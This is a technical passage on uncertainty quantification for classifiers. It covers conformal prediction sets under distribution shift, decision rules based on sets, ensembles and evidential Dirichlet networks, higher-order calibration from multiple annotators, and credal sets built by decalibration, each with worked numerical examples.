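The counts of poorly covered species are rough, because 69% of the species have fewer than 10 test photographs. A species with one test photograph can only have a measured coverage of 0% or 100%. But Ding and colleagues obtained similar overall results on a reduced data set with 100 test photographs per species, so small samples don't explain the pattern.

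### Distribution shift

Coverage can fail without warning when new cases no longer resemble the calibration cases. Suppose a developer calibrates a moderation classifier in January so that 10% of true labels score above the threshold. By June, users have adopted new slang, and 30% of true labels score above it, so coverage has fallen from 90% to 70%. The sets may look no different, because a classifier that confidently mistakes the new slang for harmless chat will still produce sets with one label. Deliberate evasion is worse, because someone who rewrites a message until the classifier passes it is selecting cases where the set omits the true label.

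One repair gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose 80% of the calibration messages are in English and 20% in Spanish, but the messages seen in use are half English and half Spanish. Each English case then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each Spanish case gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold becomes the smallest score for which the calibration cases at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, including the new case's weight. When all the weights are equal, this is the same as the ordinary rule.

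Weighting works if only the mix of inputs has changed and the developer knows the weights, though the developer usually has to estimate them. A similar method handles a change in how common each label is. Neither method helps if the definition of "harmful" has changed, or if the new messages are in a language with no calibration cases.

A different approach, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the error rate after every case:

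α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here α_t is the error rate used for case t, miss_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the error rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.001. Adding up the changes over T cases gives

average miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT)

The error rate cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. At 0, the set contains every label, so it always includes the true one, and at 1 it is empty, so it always misses. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. If α_1 is 0.1, the gap is below one percentage point after 10,000 cases for any data.

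This removes the need for exchangeability, but it requires the true label soon after each prediction. A moderation team that reviews only a small share of messages can't supply those labels. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so a week of needlessly large sets can offset a week of poor coverage. Hullman and colleagues suggest that research should examine how well people notice shifts in the data that a model fails to detect.

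### Evaluating prediction sets

The basic check is coverage on new labelled cases, but a useless method can pass it. A method that ignores its input and outputs every label 90% of the time and no label otherwise has exactly 90% coverage. Evaluations therefore also report average set size, which is comparable only between methods with similar coverage.

Grouping the sets by size shows whether coverage is the same for cases that look easy and cases that look hard. The following figures are invented:

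| Labels in the set | Number of sets | Sets with the true label | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 800 | 768 | 96% |
| 2 | 160 | 132 | 82.5% |
| All sizes | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A user who trusts every set equally would be too confident in those with two labels. Checking coverage by set size is useful because the user can always see the size. Checking it by group or class requires more information and more data. In a group of 50 cases with a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so moderate gaps between small groups may be noise.

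How much a set's size matters depends on who uses it. Ding and colleagues simulated an expert, who identifies the right species whenever the set contains it, and a guesser, who picks a label from the set at random. Only coverage matters to the expert, while a set with hundreds of labels is almost useless to the guesser. Classwise sets worked well only for users who behaved mostly like the expert. Even for these users, the simulation overstated the value of large sets because it left out the effort of searching a long list.

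### Choosing an action from a set

A prediction set has no probabilities attached to its labels, so it isn't obvious how to act on one. Kiyani and colleagues identify a kind of decision maker for whom a set is sufficient, one who wants the highest utility they can count on with probability at least 1 − α. This quantity is known in finance as the value at risk. When α = 0.1, a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.85 and otherwise 0 has a value at risk of 0. Raising the probability of winning to 0.95 raises the value at risk to 10.

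Their main example is a classifier for chest X-rays with four diagnoses and four possible actions. The utilities are:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a patient has an 85% chance of being normal and a 15% chance of having COVID-19. Doing nothing has the highest expected utility, at 8.5, compared with 4.6 for more testing. A 90% set must contain both conditions. The max-min rule chooses the action whose worst utility over the labels in the set is highest. The actions' worst utilities are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the rule selects more testing.

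Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best guarantee to someone who knows only the set and its coverage. They also prove a more surprising result. Even someone who knows the true probabilities can do no better, by this standard, than the max-min rule with a well-designed set. To see why, take the best possible policy, and let a(x) be its action for input x and v(x) the utility that it promises. Now collect the labels for which the action keeps that promise:

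C(x) = { y : u(a(x), y) ≥ v(x) }

The true label is in C(x) exactly when the utility of a(x) is at least v(x), so the sets have coverage of at least 1 − α. The action a(x) yields at least v(x) for every label in C(x), so the max-min rule on C(x) also guarantees a utility of at least v(x) for these labels.

A limitation of this result is that the set C(x) depends on the utilities u, so users with different utilities need different sets. According to *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026), the max-min rule's guarantee is valid for any set with the right coverage, but it is strongest for the optimized set. Calibrated probabilities are more flexible because all users who maximize expected utility can act on the same ones. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether a single output could serve all risk-averse users in the same way.

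In the X-ray experiment, acting on calibrated probabilities to maximize expected utility gave the highest average utility but led to no action for over 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. The optimized sets reduced that share to below 10% at α = 0.02, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a film recommendation task, optimized sets at α = 0.05 led to 75% fewer recommendations of films that the user would rate 1 or 2, while average utility fell by 15%.

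These results are weaker evidence for prediction sets than they seem, because the experiment mostly compares two attitudes to risk under questionable utilities. If a patient is either normal or has COVID-19, taking no action has the highest expected utility in the table whenever the chance of COVID-19 is below about 43%, a threshold few doctors would accept. A heavier penalty for missed cases would also make someone who maximizes expected utility more cautious, without any prediction sets.

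The max-min rule also ignores everything outside the set. If a patient has a 5% chance of COVID-19 and is otherwise normal, a 95% set may contain only "normal", and the rule selects no action however terrible a missed case would be. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, address this by minimizing the worst expected loss that is consistent with the set's coverage:

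L_in + α · max(L_out − L_in, 0)

L_in and L_out are an action's largest losses for labels inside and outside the set, where loss is 10 minus the utility in the table. With the set {normal} and α = 0.05, "no action" has a worst expected loss of 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and "more testing" has 6. If missing COVID-19 had a loss of 200 instead of 10, the figure for "no action" would rise to 10, and "more testing" would be the better choice. The derivation assumes 95% coverage for every input, which is generally impossible to guarantee. Wang and Dobriban apply the rule to sets with ordinary marginal coverage and report fewer critical mistakes than with the max-min rule.

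Someone who wants to maximize expected utility, rather than plan for the worst case, has no single correct way to use a prediction set. Hullman and colleagues consider three labels with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set that contains the last two. One user might divide the 95% between those two in proportion to their priors, giving them 0.63 and 0.32. Another might give them 0.5 each. Both users can be wrong, because the correct probabilities depend on how often each label occurs with that particular set. A developer who doesn't know how users will decide therefore has good reason to supply calibrated probabilities along with the set.

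All of these rules also assume that the action doesn't change the label. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, but not for a prediction of whether the patient will recover, which depends on the treatment. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) shows that in such cases, coverage must apply to the outcome under the action the set leads to. The developer therefore has to design the sets and the decision rule together.

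## A distribution over probabilities: Dirichlet networks and classifier ensembles

A second-order distribution assigns weights to the possible values of the label probabilities, whereas a prediction set only lists labels. A classifier can therefore output Beta(500, 500) where it has plenty of evidence and Beta(1, 1) where it has none. Usually, either several networks each output probabilities, which users treat as a sample from the distribution, or a single network outputs the distribution's parameters. Both methods are easy to run, but checking whether the resulting distribution is right is hard.

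### Samples from several networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Each network outputs its own probabilities. Their average is the ensemble's prediction, and their spread is its estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere because they started from different weights.

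Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so some developers use Monte Carlo dropout instead. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs each input through the network many times, so every pass uses a slightly different network and gives slightly different probabilities. This needs only one training run, but the spread of the probabilities depends partly on the dropout rate. At a rate close to zero, all passes give nearly the same probabilities, however little data the network has seen.

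The usual way to summarize the spread is the entropy formula that Bickford Smith and colleagues criticize. The entropy of a distribution p over labels is H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k, in units called nats. If p̄ is the average of the members' distributions p_i, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_i) + mutual information

The two terms on the right are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The mutual information measures how much the label would reveal about which member's distribution it came from. For two labels, the split looks like this:

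| Members' probabilities for "positive" | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| All 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first three ensembles have the same average prediction but differ in how their uncertainty splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The third row is the earlier Beta(1, 1) example in nats, where the aleatoric estimate is little more than a guess.

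The last row shows a different problem, which is that the mutual information is zero whenever the members agree, even if they are all wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, about how close the trained model is to the best model of its type, and model uncertainty, about whether that type of model can fit the truth. More data removes only approximation uncertainty. If every member has the same architecture and it can't represent some pattern, a large data set can lead them all to the same mistake.

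*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with an artificial problem whose true probability varies slowly in some places and rapidly in others. With a large training set, an ensemble became highly confident in a region where it had failed to fit the rapid variation.

### Dirichlet parameters from one network

An evidential network replaces the softmax layer with one that outputs a positive number α_k for each label. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution and work like counts of past observations. Dirichlet(5, 3, 2) and Dirichlet(500, 300, 200) both have mean (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but the second is far more concentrated. A single pass through the network gives the whole distribution.

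The training data contain only labels, so the loss has to compare a distribution over probabilities with a label. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, analyse the common form

L(Q, y) = E_(p~Q)[ℓ(p, y)] + λ · KL(Q, U)

Here Q is the predicted distribution, y is the observed label, and ℓ is an ordinary loss such as squared error. The KL divergence measures how far Q is from U, the uniform distribution over all possible probabilities. The developer sets λ, the weight on this penalty.

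Without the penalty, the method always produces full certainty. For two labels and squared error, the first term equals (y − m)² + V, where m and V are the mean and variance of Q. Any variance adds to the loss, so the best choice is V = 0, however many cases the network has seen. Bengs and colleagues prove the same for any convex ℓ, including the logarithmic loss.

So the penalty alone keeps the distribution spread out. Their analysis includes a general formula for the best Q, which has a simple form for two labels and the logarithmic loss. Suppose a flexible network treats N training cases alike, and a share m of them are positive. The loss is lowest at

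Beta(1 + m/λ, 1 + (1 − m)/λ)

With λ = 0.01 and evenly split labels, the network should output Beta(51, 51) regardless of the number of cases, N. Starting from Beta(1, 1) and counting observations gives Beta(1 + mN, 1 + (1 − m)N), which matches the network's output only if λ = 1/N. Bengs and colleagues consider lowering λ as the data grow, but object that this controls the uncertainty from outside. A single λ would also be wrong for most inputs, since some have many similar training cases and others have few.

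In their simulations with a fair coin, the result depended heavily on λ. They measured the entropy of the best distribution on a scale from 0 bits, for complete certainty about the coin's bias, to 9.97 bits, for a uniform distribution. After ten tosses, the entropy was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.38 with λ = 0.1 and 9.96 with λ = 10. More tosses lowered the last two figures, which suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once per data set rather than once per toss. Even so, 1,000 tosses with λ = 0.1 gave the same entropy, 4.87, as 100,000 tosses with λ = 10, so a user who sees only the output can't tell a small data set from one a hundred times larger.

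*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) describes a variant called the posterior network, which tries to tie the parameters to the amount of relevant data. To set the parameter for each class, the network estimates how typical the new input is of that class, multiplies this by the number of training cases in the class to get a count, and adds 1. Counts of 4, 2 and 1 give Dirichlet(5, 3, 2). Unfamiliar inputs get counts near zero, so their distribution is almost uniform. This is a sensible way to handle such inputs, but the counts depend on how accurate the typicality estimate is, and the training loss is still essentially the one above.

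### Why one label per input is not enough

A better loss would not solve the problem, because the labels lack the necessary information. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. If the classifier outputs 0.5 for a large group of scans, each scan may be truly ambiguous, with a probability of 0.5, or half may have a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, with the classifier unable to tell them apart. Half of the labels are positive either way. If every scan is different and has one label, no number of scans will distinguish the two cases.

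The same fact limits every loss function. Suppose someone's true belief is the second-order distribution Q, and they report R. Their expected loss is

E_(p~Q)[Σ_y p(y) · L(R, y)] = Σ_y p̄(y) · L(R, y)

where p̄ is the mean of Q. The right side depends on Q only through its mean. Now take two beliefs with equal means, such as Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500). Any report has the same expected loss under both, so the best reports are also the same. No loss can make Beta(1, 1) the single best report for a person with the first belief and Beta(500, 500) the single best report for a person with the second.

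Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, reach this conclusion by a longer argument and also state a stronger theorem that, for two kinds of loss, an honest report cannot even tie for the best expected score. The first kind gives a lower loss exactly when the mean of the report assigns more probability to the observed label. The second includes losses that strongly penalize certainty.

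The stronger theorem seems overstated, because with two labels, an honest report minimizes squared error applied to the report's mean, which is a loss of the first kind. But every other report with the same mean also minimizes it, so this exception gives no incentive to report the spread honestly.

These results don't rule out second-order distributions from Bayesian inference. A person who tosses one coin repeatedly can start with a Beta(1, 1) prior and update it by counting heads and tails. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to work this way, with a prior that influences the answer. For a classifier, someone must also decide which inputs count as tosses of the same coin. Ahdritz and colleagues note that the standard guarantee for Bayesian methods assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities, which is often difficult or impossible to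 test.

### What a second label adds

Suppose two doctors label each X-ray independently. If every scan has a probability of 0.5, the doctors agree on 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of scans on average. If half the scans have a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, they agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82%.

The rate of disagreement also gives a direct estimate of both kinds of uncertainty. Two independent labels for an input with probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Half of the disagreement rate D is therefore the average of p(1 − p), which is the aleatoric uncertainty under squared error. If a share m of all labels are positive, the variance of the true probabilities within the group is

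V = m(1 − m) − D/2

This gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 for the mixed ones.

A second label for each input also makes it possible to estimate how far a forecast q is from the true probability p. Squared error on one label includes both this gap and the randomness of the label. If the two labels y_1 and y_2 are independent, the product (y_1 − q)(y_2 − q) has an expected value of (q − p)², so its average over many inputs estimates the mean squared gap without the label noise.

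The two labels must be independent given the input, and this requirement is easy to violate. If the second doctor copies the first on 20% of the truly ambiguous scans, the two agree on 60% of those scans. The formula then gives V = 0.05, as if the true probabilities varied by about 0.22 on either side of 0.5. Some labels also can't be repeated, since a patient either recovers or doesn't. Ahdritz and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that it is inherent in the task. Moderation teams can meet the requirement more easily by sending the same message to two reviewers, and developers of reward models can ask two annotators to compare the same pair of responses.

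### Predicting pairs of labels

Johnson and colleagues train a classifier on pairs of labels from two random annotators, using the ordinary logarithmic loss. The classifier outputs a probability for each possible pair, so for ten labels the output is a 10 × 10 table. The table gives both the probability p(y) of a label y and the probability p(y | y) that the second annotator chooses y given that the first one did.

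If the classifier has the right probability, the first annotator's choice adds nothing, and the two numbers are equal. Johnson and colleagues compare the opposite case to a student who does better by looking at someone else's answer. They estimate the epistemic variance for label y as

V(y) = p(y) · (p(y | y) − p(y))

Under the earlier rule, one positive observation moves a mean of m to m + V/m. For the mixed X-rays, a first positive label raises the probability of a second one from 0.5 to 0.82, so V/0.5 = 0.32 and V = 0.16.

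If the pair predictions are calibrated, V(y) equals the average squared difference between p(y) and the true probability among inputs with the same output. At most a share β of these inputs can then have a true probability further than √(V/β) from p(y). With V = 0.0005 and β = 0.05, at least 95% of the true probabilities lie within 0.1 of the prediction. With V = 0.16 and the same β, the bound is 1.79, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

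For problems with two labels, they also give a version that works when the classifier is badly calibrated. It corrects the estimated variance using the product (y_1 − q)(y_2 − q) on a separate set of cases that were each labelled twice. The resulting intervals contain the true probability for a chosen share of inputs, which the Venn–Abers interval doesn't guarantee. This guarantee holds on average over inputs, as coverage does for conformal sets.

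### Higher-order calibration

Two labels per input determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not their full distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues define a stricter standard for the full second-order distribution, called higher-order calibration. A classifier meets it if, across all inputs for which it outputs the same distribution Q, the true probabilities are distributed exactly as Q. An even mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 for the X-rays is then correct only if half of the scans have a true probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.9.

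Under this condition, the average entropy of Q equals the average entropy of the true label distributions in the group, and the mutual information measures how much those distributions differ from one another. It therefore reflects differences that the classifier doesn't detect, which is not quite the same as a shortage of training data. If age affects the label but the classifier never receives the patient's age, more scans without ages won't reduce the mutual information.

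No one observes the true probabilities, so the practical version uses k independent labels per input and compares their predicted distribution with the observed one. At k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and as k grows it slowly approaches the full standard. For a binary classifier that passes the test perfectly, the theorem bounds the average remaining error in the probabilities by 1/(2√k), which is 0.35 at k = 2 and 0.05 at k = 100.

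Small values of k can still be enough for particular quantities. Two annotators per input are enough to split uncertainty under squared error, because the split needs only the mean and variance. Entropy can require more. Suppose 32% of inputs have a probability of 0, 36% have 0.5 and 32% have 1. Two annotators agree on 82% of these inputs, the same as for the even mixture of 0.1 and 0.9, but the average entropy is 0.25 nats instead of 0.33. A third annotator doesn't help, since all three agree on 73% of inputs in both cases. With four, the rates of full agreement are 68.5% and 65.6%, so a large sample is enough to distinguish the mixtures.

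The simplest way to reach this kind of calibration is to group inputs by an existing classifier's output and record, for each input, the share of its k labels that were positive. Together, these shares form the second-order distribution for the whole group. To get within a distance of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1,000 inputs with two labels each per group for two classes, or about 8,200 for ten. With ten classes and five labels per input, it requires about 278,000. These are upper limits, but they show why full distributions over many labels are hard to verify.

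Like ordinary calibration, higher-order calibration has the weakness that a classifier can satisfy it by outputting the overall distribution of true probabilities for every input.

### Tests against many annotators

Johnson and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images in ten classes, each labelled by more than 50 people. The share of annotators who chose each class serves as its true probability, so one can compare a method's estimated error with its actual error. They first trained on a related set with three labels per image, then used half of the CIFAR-10H images for training and validation and the other half for testing. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image.

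The table gives squared errors summed over the classes. The calibration error in the second-to-last column measures how well the estimated errors on the original images match the actual ones.

| Method | Original: estimated | Original: actual | Original: calibration error | Harder version: estimated / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 / 0.148 |
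| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 / 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 / 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 / 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design that approximates a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model. The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate stayed at 0.014, so the disagreement between its members gave no sign that the networks had become much worse at matching the annotators. The estimates from pair prediction rose with the actual error.

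The evidential network's poor result has more than one cause. Its average predictions were only 88.5% accurate, compared with 94.9% for the ensemble, so there was far more error to estimate. Pair prediction also had an advantage, since it was the only method trained on the two labels as a pair, while the others received them as separate examples. However, on this small data set, the pair prediction models sometimes gave negative variances until the researchers added a penalty.

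A second experiment applied the idea to a small language model that answered requests for facts about the digits of π. It used the ratio p(y)/p(y | y), where p(y | y) is the probability of answer y after the model has seen y as a correct answer. If the model can't distinguish the correct digit from the other nine and always names one, each answer has a probability of 0.1, which rises to 1 after the model sees a correct answer. The ratio is 0.1, and 90% of the answers are false. If the model identifies the right digit but chooses evenly among four true phrasings, both probabilities are 0.25 and the ratio is 1. In the experiment, the share of false statements was usually a little below the theoretical limit of 1 minus the ratio. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it reached about 10,000 for some malformed answers.

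Both experiments used test cases similar to the training data, so they don't show how pair prediction behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Research on Dirichlet networks often does test unfamiliar inputs. Caprio and colleagues cite findings that evidential networks are sensitive to the penalty's strength and underestimate aleatoric uncertainty. Their method avoids treating the Dirichlet as a second-order distribution and combines the predictions of several networks into a credal set. They report state-of-the-art results at detecting images from a different data set, such as photographs of house numbers after training on CIFAR-10. Detecting unfamiliar images is useful, but this test measures only whether they tend to get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Multiplying every estimate by ten would leave the result unchanged, so a method can do well even if its estimates are far from the actual errors.

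## A set of probability distributions: credal classifiers

A credal set is the set of distributions over the labels that a classifier treats as admissible. It does not assign its members the weights that make second-order distributions so hard to verify. Most credal sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member.

Suppose an ensemble of three networks classifies the same message as follows:

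| | Threat | Insult | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Network 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Network 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lower probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Upper probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The simplest credal set contains the three outputs and all their mixtures. The lower probability of a label is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. As González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, mixing can't produce a probability outside the range of the original outputs, so the minimum and maximum over the networks give both bounds. The same holds for groups of labels. The networks give "threat or insult" probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, so its range is 0.4 to 0.8. Adding the separate bounds for the two labels would give 0.4 to 1, which is too wide.

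Many methods keep only the bounds on each label's probability and admit every distribution that satisfies them. The resulting set, a box, has the same bounds but is larger. In the example, the box includes (0.36, 0.20, 0.44), which no mixture of the three outputs can produce.

### Ignorance and the uniform prior

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed much of the theory. In *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), Levi holds that a person may use each distribution in the set to evaluate decisions without committing to any one of them. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Walley interprets the bounds as betting prices. For a ticket that pays 1 if the message is a threat, the lower probability is the highest price at which a person would buy, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell. A Bayesian has one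 price for both, whereas someone with bounds of 0.2 and 0.5 can refuse to trade at 0.3.

Advocates of credal sets argue that a uniform prior encodes more than ignorance. With the labels "threat", "insult" and "harmless", a uniform prior gives a probability of 2/3 that a message is harmful. If the developer merges the first two labels into "harmful", the probability falls to 1/2, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the message. The set of all distributions gives a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of harm in both cases.

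Bayesians reply that someone who starts with every distribution never learns. For example, if the set contains all Beta(a, b) priors, the probability of another positive after ten in a row is (a + 10)/(a + b + 10). This is close to 0 if b is huge and close to 1 if a is huge, so the range is still 0 to 1. Walley addressed this by fixing the sum a + b, though the choice of sum is also a prior assumption. Eight positives in ten cases give a range of 0.67 to 0.83 if the sum is 2, and 0.40 to 0.90 if it is 10.

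Evidence can even make a credal set wider. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose bias is completely unknown, then reveals only that the two landed the same way. The probability that the fair coin landed heads now equals the unknown bias of the other coin, so it widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Learning that the coins landed differently has the same effect. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on the bias stays at 0.5 either way, which seems more sensible.

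These objections apply most to sets meant to express complete ignorance. Classifiers usually output much narrower sets based on fitted models, and for those the harder question is why the set includes these distributions and not others.

### Building the set from trained models

Taking the lowest and highest output of an ensemble for each label is easy, but the bounds then depend on how many networks the developer trains. If the outputs vary like draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the lowest and highest is on average 2.3 standard deviations with 5 networks and 3.7 with 20. One badly trained network can also set a bound by itself. A variant called credal ensembling therefore leaves out the most distant outputs.

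Relative likelihood offers a more principled criterion. The likelihood L(h) of a model h is the probability that it gives to the observed training labels. Its relative likelihood is

γ(h) = L(h) / (highest likelihood of any model considered)

The credal set at level α contains the predictions of all models with γ(h) ≥ α. Suppose the model is a single probability θ, and 50 of 100 cases are positive. Then γ = (4θ(1 − θ))^50, which is at least 0.1 for θ between about 0.39 and 0.61. With 5,000 positives in 10,000 cases, the range shrinks to about 0.49 to 0.51. The set therefore reflects the amount of evidence without any prior weights. In this one-parameter example, an α of about 0.15 gives roughly a 95% confidence interval, but α has no such simple interpretation for a large neural network.

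Nobody can search all the possible weights of a large network, so in 2025 Löhr and colleagues approximated the set by training the members of an ensemble to reach different relative likelihoods. This still requires training several networks, which is often impossible for large models or models whose weights are not public.

### Decalibration

Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, avoid retraining by distorting the outputs of one trained classifier. Calibration methods adjust the logits to make the probabilities more accurate. Decalibration makes them worse on purpose, to see how far they can move before the training labels become too unlikely. It works as follows:

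1. Collect the classifier's logits for the training cases and choose a level α.
2. Add the same number t to the logit of class k in every training case, and recompute the likelihood of the training labels.
3. Find the smallest and largest t for which the likelihood is still at least α times its original value.
4. For a new input, add each of these two numbers to the logit of class k and apply softmax. The results are the lower and upper probabilities of class k.
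5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every class, and admit all distributions within the bounds.

The log-likelihood has a single peak as t varies, so a simple search finds both ends. If the original probability of class k is p, the shifted one is

p · e^t / (1 − p + p · e^t)

Suppose the classifier gives "threat" a probability of 0.5 for each of 100 training messages, and 50 of them are threats. With α = 0.1, t can range from about −0.43 to 0.43. A new message with an original probability of 0.2 then gets a range of 0.14 to 0.28.

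For each value of α, the method solves two small optimization problems per class, so ten classes require 20. After that, each new input needs only a few additions and softmax calculations. Shifting several logits at once would explore more alternatives but make the lower bounds hard to compute, so Hofman and colleagues shift one at a time in their experiments.

They tested the sets on CIFAR-10 images and on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with 100 annotations each. They compared the average width of the bounds with coverage, the share of inputs for which the set contains the true distribution over labels. They approximated the true distribution by the shares of annotators who chose each label. On CIFAR-10, decalibration gave a better trade-off than the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and a similar one at medium coverage. On ChaosNLI, it matched the better ensemble methods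 at both high and low coverage, while each of those methods could reach only part of the range. The ensembles were slightly better at detecting images from other data sets, but they needed around ten trained networks, compared with one for decalibration.

The share of annotators who choose a label is an imperfect substitute for the label's true probability. Suppose the true probability is 0.90, and a credal set narrows it to between 0.89 and 0.91. With 50 annotators, the observed share falls in that range only about 18% of the time, so an excellent set would appear to have very poor coverage.

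Hofman and colleagues also applied decalibration to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. Retraining either model to form an ensemble would be impractical. CLIP's training data is not available, so they computed the likelihood on CIFAR-10 training images. With TabPFN, using estimated uncertainty to choose which examples to label worked better than choosing at random.

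In the step 4 formula, the shift t is the same for every input, so the bounds for a class depend only on the probability that the original classifier gave it. As with Venn–Abers intervals, an unfamiliar message gets the same output as a familiar one with the same original probabilities. This is a serious limitation because other networks might fit the training data equally well but make different predictions for the unfamiliar message, and decalibration does not account for them. The set can still be a useful summary of how firmly the training data fix each class's logit.

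Results from other researchers are mixed. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. In one test, networks learned to classify 100 kinds of images from the softened predictions of another network. The classifier used for decalibration was 71.0% accurate, so rejecting images at random would give an average of about 71%. Rejecting them by the decalibrated sets gave only 73.3%, while Monte Carlo dropout reached 83.2% with a classifier that was almost equally accurate. When the networks learned from lightly smoothed labels instead, decalibration scored 90.7% and dropout 91.8%.

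To rank inputs by their credal sets, we also need to summarize each set as a single number. Hofman and colleagues detect unfamiliar images using the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. González-García and colleagues object that this gap has no clear meaning and requires an iterative calculation for each input. They propose half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same group of labels. In the opening example, networks 1 and 3 are furthest apart. They give "threat or insult" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.4 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.2.

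### From a set to a decision

Suppose a moderator can remove the message, leave it up or send it to a reviewer. Removing it has a loss of 0 if it is a threat, 2 if it is an insult and 8 if it is harmless. Leaving it up has losses of 10, 2 and 0. Review always has a loss of 3.9. The expected losses under the three networks are:

| | Remove | Leave up | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
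| Network 2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Network 3 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Average | 3.60 | 3.67 | 3.90 |
| Worst case | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

Averaging the networks' predictions favors removal by a small margin. The worst-case rule chooses review, because its largest expected loss over the set is smaller than that of any other action. This rule resembles the max-min rule for prediction sets, but it takes the worst case over distributions instead of labels.

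Levi's rule, known as E-admissibility, keeps every action that is optimal for at least one member of the set. Removal is best under network 1, and leaving the message up is best under networks 2 and 3. Review is not optimal under any of the three networks or any mixture of them. Removing the message with probability 0.52 and otherwise leaving it up has an expected loss of at most 3.86 under each network, and therefore under every mixture. So under any mixture, at least one of these two actions has an expected loss below 3.9. Levi's rule therefore rejects review, which is the action the worst-case rule selects.

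If the box replaces the mixtures, Levi's rule keeps all three actions, although the bounds are the same. The box contains (0.36, 0.20, 0.44), for which review has the lowest expected loss, at 3.90, compared with 3.92 for removal and 4.00 for leaving the message up. A developer who publishes only lower and upper probabilities may therefore change what users decide.

Neither rule is clearly right. The worst-case rule gives a definite answer, but a single extreme network can determine it. Levi's rule gives no member of the set priority, but it leaves the moderator with no way to choose between "remove" and "leave up". Weighting the networks to settle the choice turns the set back into a single distribution.

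### Why no fixed scoring rule rewards an honest set

Proper scoring rules work because a forecaster with one belief can rank reports by their expected score. For a forecaster with a credal set, each report has an expected score under every distribution in the set, and the best report may differ from one distribution to another. The natural extension of properness requires an honest report to do at least as well as any other report under every distribution in the set. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no useful score can meet this requirement.

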